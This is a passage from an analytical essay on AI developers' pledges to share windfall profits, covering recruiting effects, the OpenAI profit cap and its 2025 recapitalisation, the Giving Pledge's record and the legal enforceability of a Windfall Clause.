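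Social responsibility can also make staff behave worse. In *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 3,000 workers and found that 20% more of them shirked when the employer introduced a charitable programme. List and Momeni think moral licensing was the cause.

These workers were doing short, simple jobs, and their employer's generosity cost them nothing. But AI researchers often own shares, so a pledge of company stock reduces their wealth. An employee with $10 million of Anthropic stock would lose about $500,000 from an unexpected 5% pledge. The public would receive $140,000 for every dollar she lost, so she might well approve even if she cared only slightly about strangers.

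Employees can approve of a pledge without accepting lower pay because of it. Anthropic's fund will exist whether or not any particular researcher works there, so someone who only wants the public to have the money can take a better-paid job elsewhere. The pledge helps recruiting only if people value belonging to the company that made it. Anthropic's matching of staff donations may be a better recruiting tool, because only employees can direct that money.

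### Pay and loyalty at AI companies

AI companies began offering researchers unusually large sums in 2025. In June, Sam Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. In May, the venture capital firm SignalFire had estimated that 80% of employees stayed for two years at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

Meta had the lowest retention and made the largest pay offers, which fits the idea that less admired employers have to pay more. But Meta had also fallen behind in AI and needed to catch up quickly. Google DeepMind retained staff almost as well as Anthropic did, without a comparable pledge. SignalFire published its estimates more than a year before Anthropic announced its fund, so at most they reflect the company's general reputation and its founders' earlier promises.

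Anthropic's staff have also had a strong financial reason to stay. The company's valuation rose about eightfold between September 2025 and when it went public, though the share price rose less because the company issued new shares. Insiders usually can't sell until some months after a company goes public. Once they can, many of Anthropic's employees will be rich enough to leave, and retention will be a better test of loyalty.

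OpenAI's founders discussed a public commitment as a recruiting aid almost from the start. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI published in 2024, co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that the company could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes."

Sutskever expected openness to help OpenAI recruit mainly while it was young. He was writing about sharing research rather than profits, and he still wanted everyone to benefit from the finished technology. But if benefit-sharing pledges help recruitment in the same way, newcomers gain the most from making them, as critics would expect.

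Commitment to a mission didn't remove the need for good pay. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's first recruits. According to emails later released in a lawsuit, he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year, even though he believed the mission motivated all of them.

### Do leaders or laggards gain more from recruiting?

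A leader has a larger payroll, so saving the same percentage of pay is worth more to it. Suppose a leader with a 30% chance of winning spends $5 billion a year on pay, and a laggard with a 1% chance spends $100 million. The leader's payroll is fifty times as large, but the expected cost of its pledge is only thirty times as large. The table shows how much of each firm's expected cost the savings would cover if payments are 41 years away and the savings last forever.

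| Reduction in pay that staff accept | Share of leader's cost covered | Share of laggard's cost covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both firms | 13% | 8% |
| 10% at both firms | 26% | 15% |
| 5% at the leader, 10% at the laggard | 13% | 15% |

If staff at both firms respond equally to a pledge, the recruiting benefit is larger for the leader. That advantage disappears if the laggard's staff accept twice the pay reduction, which is possible because a firm that can't match its rivals' pay tends to attract people who care about other things. But Hedblom and colleagues found that a social purpose and good pay reinforced each other, which would favour a leader that can offer both.

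Neither firm would sign a pledge for the wage savings alone. With payments ten years away, a 5% wage reduction would cover only about 0.5% of the leader's cost. The same saving, worth about $2.5 billion in total, would be less than 4% of the $70 billion that Anthropic put into its fund, so Anthropic must have had other reasons.

The main benefit, though, may be attracting a few exceptional researchers rather than lowering wages. They could improve a firm's odds, which would help a laggard much more relative to its costs. Suppose a pledge attracts people who raise a firm's chance of winning by one percentage point. With payments 41 years away, that point is worth about $6.7 billion before the pledge. This is five times the laggard's expected cost, even after that cost doubles to $1.3 billion, but only a third of the leader's $20.1 billion cost.

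Recruiting therefore gives leaders a larger benefit in dollars but probably gives laggards a better reason to sign. A laggard might make a pledge to help it catch up. If the pledge attracts the right people, the public's claim on the company becomes more likely to pay out, so a laggard's signature can be more than the empty gesture critics tend to see.

### Evidence that would settle it

Anthropic's optional additions to its fund will be a better test of investors' reactions than its flotation was, because its shares now trade publicly. If investors thought a 2% addition had a 50% chance of happening, the share price would already reflect half its cost, and an announcement should lower the price by about 1%. Shares often move that much for no clear reason, so researchers would need several announcements to detect the effect. They would learn more from a large, unexpected pledge by Alphabet.

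Companies could study recruiting much sooner by mentioning a pledge in a randomly chosen half of their messages to candidates. Suppose 20% of candidates normally reply and the pledge raises that to 25%, the same proportional increase that Hedblom and colleagues found in applications. A company would need to send each version to about 1,100 people to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It could then compare the pay each group accepted with the offers they had from rivals. A large developer could probably run this experiment within a year, but a small laboratory would have to pool its results with others.

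## Does a pledge made early still bind a firm that takes the lead?

A firm that signs a pledge while it is behind may later take the lead, and a promise that cost it almost nothing then becomes very expensive. Advocates of early pledges hope that by then the firm will face reputational lock-in, meaning that it would lose more by openly breaking the promise than by keeping it. If they are right, it matters much less that laggards are the most willing to sign, because some of them will win and still owe the money.

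O'Keefe and colleagues call the Windfall Clause a "time-sensitive project" because the expected cost of signing rises as a firm pulls ahead. In the earlier calculations, it rose from $649 million to as much as $511 billion. But that increase also gives a firm that has already signed a reason to leave. Bova and colleagues expected firms to stay in an early agreement, though most leaders in their base case would do better outside it.

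### How much breaking a promise has to cost

A firm that cares only about money will keep its promise as long as:

Cost of breaking the promise > payment due

A firm that breaks its pledge could face court-ordered payments, new taxes or rules from angry politicians, and the loss of customers and staff. In the 2060 example, the firm owes $488 billion a year, or 9.8% of its profit, so it pays only if refusing would cost it more than that. The share rises to nearly half for the largest windfalls, so the penalty for refusing has to be heaviest for them.

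In practice, a firm that takes the lead may face a lighter penalty for breaking its pledge. A company with close rivals could easily lose a tenth of its profit if it disgusted its customers. A company that earns several per cent of the world's output probably has few close rivals, so its customers would have few alternatives. Politicians would have more to gain by taxing such a company, but they would probably keep the money in their own country, and they have little reason to enforce a promise to share it with the rest of the world.

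O'Keefe and colleagues describe a company that offered to share a windfall it had never promised to anyone. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Political fear can make a company offer money, but Union Minière chose the amount, and the Congolese had no way to claim it.

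### The Giving Pledge's record

The Giving Pledge is the best-known test of a promise that relies on reputation alone. More than 250 individuals and couples have signed it since 2010. In 2025, the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American research group, examined how many had given away half their wealth. By its count, eight of the 22 deceased American signatories had done so, as had only one couple among the original American signatories still alive, Laura and John Arnold.

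The pledge's organisers called the report misleading and said it left out major forms of giving. The result does depend heavily on how one counts. Signatories may leave the money in their wills, so a living billionaire who has given little hasn't broken the promise yet. Many also give to foundations they control, which counts as giving even if the money takes decades to reach a working charity.

The counting is even harder when fortunes grow. Suppose a woman signs when she has $10 billion and gives away $5 billion, and the rest then grows to $20 billion. Organisers can correctly say that she has donated half of what she had when she signed, and critics can correctly say that she has donated only a fifth of the $25 billion she has either given away or still owns.

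Eight out of 22 is a poor record, though it doesn't show how much the signatories would have given without the pledge. The larger problem for reputational lock-in is that almost nobody can be caught breaking a promise with no deadline. The public can punish a company for refusing to pay only if people can see that a payment was due. Anthropic's co-founders have set no date for their 80% pledge and can revoke it. A Windfall Clause makes a missed payment easier to see because it specifies an amount for every year.

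### OpenAI capped investors' profits when it was small

OpenAI comes closest to a full test of lock-in, because it promised the public most of its extreme gains while it was small and later became a leader. It had about 100 employees and was not trying to build commercial products when it announced its profit cap in March 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). It expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff, which it could not raise as a nonprofit. Vice cited a report that the change from a nonprofit was meant to help OpenAI compete with groups such as Google DeepMind, which had a far richer parent.

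OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. As TechCrunch pointed out, someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. But OpenAI said that, if it succeeded, it expected to create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe investors and staff, so by its own forecast the nonprofit would receive nearly all of that value.

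In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it was legally and personally committed to its mission but might change how it carried out the plan "as the world changes." It did not promise that the profit cap would be permanent.

At first OpenAI's profit caps became stricter. The company had expected to set lower caps for later investors as the risk fell, and Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested that July, was not part of the round capped at 100 times. According to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated each later cap with the investor, and Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". OpenAI could ask more of new investors because they had less risk to bear, so its terms tightened as its prospects improved, which is the opposite of what critics would expect.

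The terms loosened after ChatGPT made OpenAI famous. In 2023, *The Economist* reported a rule change under which the 100-times profit cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, it would pass 600 times after ten years and 1,500 times after 15. OpenAI could have kept a nominal cap while the public's share of any distant windfall shrank towards zero.

### Investors wanted the cap removed

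OpenAI completed a recapitalisation on 28 October 2025 that replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft received roughly 27%, and the other 47% went to staff and other investors. Every owner now gains in proportion to the company's growth, without a cap.

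Investors strongly influenced this result. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reported that SoftBank had approved $22.5 billion in funding on condition that OpenAI finish restructuring. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on about 49% of the profits. The Decoder says this complicated the plans.

The simple lock-in condition leaves out this kind of pressure. It compares what a firm would lose by breaking its promise with the payment due. OpenAI owed no payment in 2025, but keeping the cap already put $22.5 billion of funding at risk. A leading developer that needs money for computing may want to change its pledge many years before it earns a windfall.

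OpenAI also didn't have to break a contract, because the nonprofit's board agreed to the change the investors wanted. Most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the business. A pledge binds a firm much less if the body meant to collect the money can be persuaded to accept less.

### What the public would receive under each set of terms

The old and new terms divide the money very differently, depending on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors and staff had claims on $50 billion of investment, capped at an average of ten times that amount. The nonprofit would then have received nothing until they had been paid $500 billion. In the table, "value" means everything the company ever pays its owners. The table excludes tax and any shares sold after the recapitalisation, and counts everything the foundation receives as the public's share.

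| Terms | Public's share of $500 billion | Public's share of $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Cap averaging ten times | Nothing | $4.5 trillion |
| Same cap after rising 20% a year for ten years | Nothing | $1.9 trillion |
| 26% stake | $130 billion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does better under the new terms if the company pays out less than about $676 billion, and worse above that. From a $5 trillion payout, the foundation receives less than a third of what the fixed cap would have given it. The second row assumes that the reported 20% rise applied to every investor's cap. If it did, 15 years of increases would have lifted the investors' total claim to $7.7 trillion, and the public would have received nothing even from a $5 trillion payout.

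OpenAI's actual caps may have been quite different from the assumed average. If they averaged five times, the nonprofit would have received $250 billion in the smaller case, more than its new stake provides. In the larger case, the nonprofit would receive more under the fixed cap than from its 26% stake unless the average is above 74 times.

The public would originally have received every dollar above the investors' cap and nothing below it. It now receives 26 cents of each dollar, whether above or below the cap. A charity might reasonably prefer this, since a modest success is more likely than an enormous one. But Bostrom proposed sharing a windfall because of the enormous outcomes, and the public has given up most of its claim on those.

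The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. OpenAI describes this additional equity as "significant". The warrant pays out only if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, which requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would take its value from $500 billion to $5 trillion, so the warrant would begin to pay out only at the table's higher value. A windfall in 2060 would come 20 years too late to count.

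Selling new shares could reduce the foundation's stake further. If the new shares made up a fifth of the enlarged company and the foundation bought none, its stake would fall from 26% to 20.8%. The foundation might still be better off, because the company would have the new investors' money.

### State officials could block the deal, but donors sued too late

The public had someone to represent it in 2025 because OpenAI had begun as a charity. In Delaware, the attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. OpenAI dropped that plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened.

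Jennings's conditions were mainly about control. The nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Jennings also hired a financial adviser to help her judge whether the nonprofit was getting a fair deal.

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) contains similar terms and is easier to enforce. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission. A San Francisco court will settle any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta also relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. But the agreement sets no minimum for the foundation's stake or spending, and the foundation's board may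 give up its controlling shares. Bonta also bargained for California's own interests, as the first term on the list commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in the state.

Some experts doubted that the conditions would be enough. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported worries that OpenAI was misusing tax exemptions meant for charities. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. Its board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, which supports Weissman's view that the nonprofit lacked real control.

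Elon Musk, an early donor who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued to reverse its shift to a for-profit structure. He argued that Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charity's purpose. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026), and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

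The ruling didn't decide whether OpenAI had broken its promise, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, and he filed in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). According to Bloomberg Law's *Jury Says Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI* (2026), jurors thought he had known enough to sue years earlier. His lawyer, Steven Molo, dismissed the foundation's stake of about a quarter by comparing OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. Molo told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal.

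The case does show how gradual changes to a promise can go unchallenged in court. Each step may look too small to be worth a lawsuit, and by the time the overall change is obvious, the deadline for objecting to the early steps may have passed. Time limits can also protect a pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a Windfall Clause would be difficult to challenge long after signing, partly for procedural reasons of this kind.

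### A diluted promise or a forced transfer?

One reading of this history is that OpenAI diluted its promise once the promise became expensive. It adopted the cap when a windfall was remote, agreed to raise it when success looked likely, and removed it when investors made that a condition of further funding. The critics would have predicted each of these steps. The part of the promise that mattered most in a windfall also shrank the most.

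The nonprofit's spending supports this reading. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*, found that its annual expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year it created the business. In 2024, it gave out $7.6 million in grants. The foundation has since committed $25 billion, but without a timetable. At the rate of $1 billion a year that it announced in March 2026, the $25 billion would take 25 years. (Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, told Beaty that tax filings are a poor measure of whether OpenAI's products serve its mission.)

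The other reading is that the early promise still forced an unusually large transfer. Few companies would give a charity shares worth $130 billion just as they took the lead in their industry. The foundation's stake was worth nearly twice as much as the shares Anthropic later put into its own fund, and it is several times larger than the 1% to 5% of equity that OpenAI reportedly discussed offering in 2026. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, adds that the nonprofit now has a direct route to major resources before anyone builds human-level AI, whereas under the cap it might have waited decades.

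Both readings are accurate, but they describe different parts of the promise. The public kept a large share of an ordinary success and lost most of its claim on an extreme one. The second reading is still a serious problem for the argument about adverse selection, because a promise that cost a laggard little became worth more than $100 billion after the laggard became a leader.

The OpenAI case is much weaker evidence for reputational lock-in. Critics had accused OpenAI of abandoning its mission for years, but it kept to its original plan until two state attorneys general, who have legal power over charities, objected. SoftBank's funding condition probably strengthened their position, because a long delay could have cost OpenAI $22.5 billion. An ordinary company that signed a pledge would not be controlled by a charity, so an attorney general would have much less reason to intervene.

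### A firm that owes trillions can spend trillions to escape

A binding contract doesn't depend on public anger, but as the AI safety researcher Jan Leike argued in 2020, it gives the winner a strong reason to look for loopholes. If a clause took all profit above $1 trillion, as Bostrom first suggested, a firm that earned $11 trillion could rationally spend almost $10 trillion on lawyers to escape it for a single year. If the organisers had spent $10 million on drafting the contract, the firm could outspend them by nearly a million to one.

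Leike doubted that courts had ever dealt with anything similar. In one famously unequal case, two activists spent about £30,000 defending themselves against McDonald's, which reportedly spent several million pounds, a ratio still well below a thousand to one.

The figures are less extreme under the brackets that O'Keefe and colleagues propose. At 2026 levels of world output, a firm with $11 trillion of profit would owe about $2 trillion. It would spend nearly that much to avoid paying only if it were almost certain to succeed. Extra spending also brings diminishing returns, since a judge reads the same contract however many lawyers the firm employs. The distributor could promise its own lawyers a share of what they recovered. American states used similar incentive fees when they sued tobacco companies. They won a $206 billion settlement, and their legal fees exceeded $8 billion. But even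 with the best lawyers, the distributor would be bound by the wording its predecessors had agreed to.

O'Keefe and colleagues try to close some obvious loopholes. A signatory could not lawfully pay out its profits as dividends first, because American companies have to account for their debts before paying shareholders. It also wouldn't gain by selling its AI to a company that hadn't signed, because the sale price would count as profit and the clause would apply to it.

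This second defence works only if the price reflects what the AI is worth. Suppose a developer with no other profit sold its most promising system for $100 billion in 2026, before anyone knew it would earn trillions. The developer would owe nothing, because the clause charges nothing on profits below about $128 billion. Its shareholders would regret the sale unless they also owned shares in the buyer, but many large investors own shares in several AI companies. O'Keefe and colleagues think a transfer designed to avoid the clause could break American rules against fraud and bad faith, but they don't claim to have found every way to avoid it.

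### Courts may offer too little, too early or too late

John Bridge, who wrote *England & Wales & Windfalls* as a law student, argues that English courts would be less helpful. He lists weak remedies for breach as a problem with no easy fix. English judges have also been hostile to general duties of good faith, so a developer might be free to follow the contract's wording while defeating its purpose.

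The difficulty is greatest if the developer breaks the contract before it earns the windfall, for example by secretly selling the technology. Courts usually award the value of what the other side lost, judged at the time of the breach, and ignore losses that seem to be "remote speculation". A distributor would have to persuade a judge that a company with ordinary profits was about to earn more than 1% of the world's output. If the distributor waited until the windfall had arrived, the claim would be much easier to prove, but the money might belong to somebody else by then. Musk's case suggests that it might also be too late to sue.

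A judge can sometimes order a developer to keep its promise instead of paying compensation. But English courts usually won't do this if the promise was a pure gift, if compensation seems adequate, or if the order would make the developer break a contract with an innocent buyer.

Weak remedies can make breaking the pledge profitable. Suppose a firm owes $488 billion and has a 60% chance of having to pay in full if it refuses. Refusing has an expected cost of $293 billion, so the firm saves an expected $195 billion, before legal fees and damage to its reputation. If better drafting raised the chance to 90%, the expected saving would fall to $49 billion, and the legal fees and reputational damage would be much more likely to outweigh it.

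To improve the odds, Bridge mainly suggests having a panel of experts, chosen in advance, value the distributor's loss. They would probably know more than a judge about how close a developer was to a windfall. But the developer would have to agree to the panel, and would prefer experts sceptical about AI. Bridge also suggests a term in which both sides accept that a windfall is not remote speculation, but thinks courts would probably strike it out as a penalty. It would also help if the distributor gave the developer something in return for the promise, so that the contract was no longer a pure gift.

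O'Keefe and colleagues' other suggestions include making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees and letting the distributor use any AI that might give the signatory an advantage in court. Each of these terms makes the promise harder to escape, and so more expensive for a firm that expects to win. They are easiest to obtain from a laggard, which expects never to need a way out.

Both Bridge and O'Keefe et al. see advantages in giving the distributor shares. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over unique shares than to pay a sum of money, and shares that the distributor already owns would be even harder to withhold. The terms would also have to stop the distributor from giving up its claim too easily. The OpenAI nonprofit, for example, had a right to everything above the cap, but its own board agreed to exchange that right for a 26% stake.
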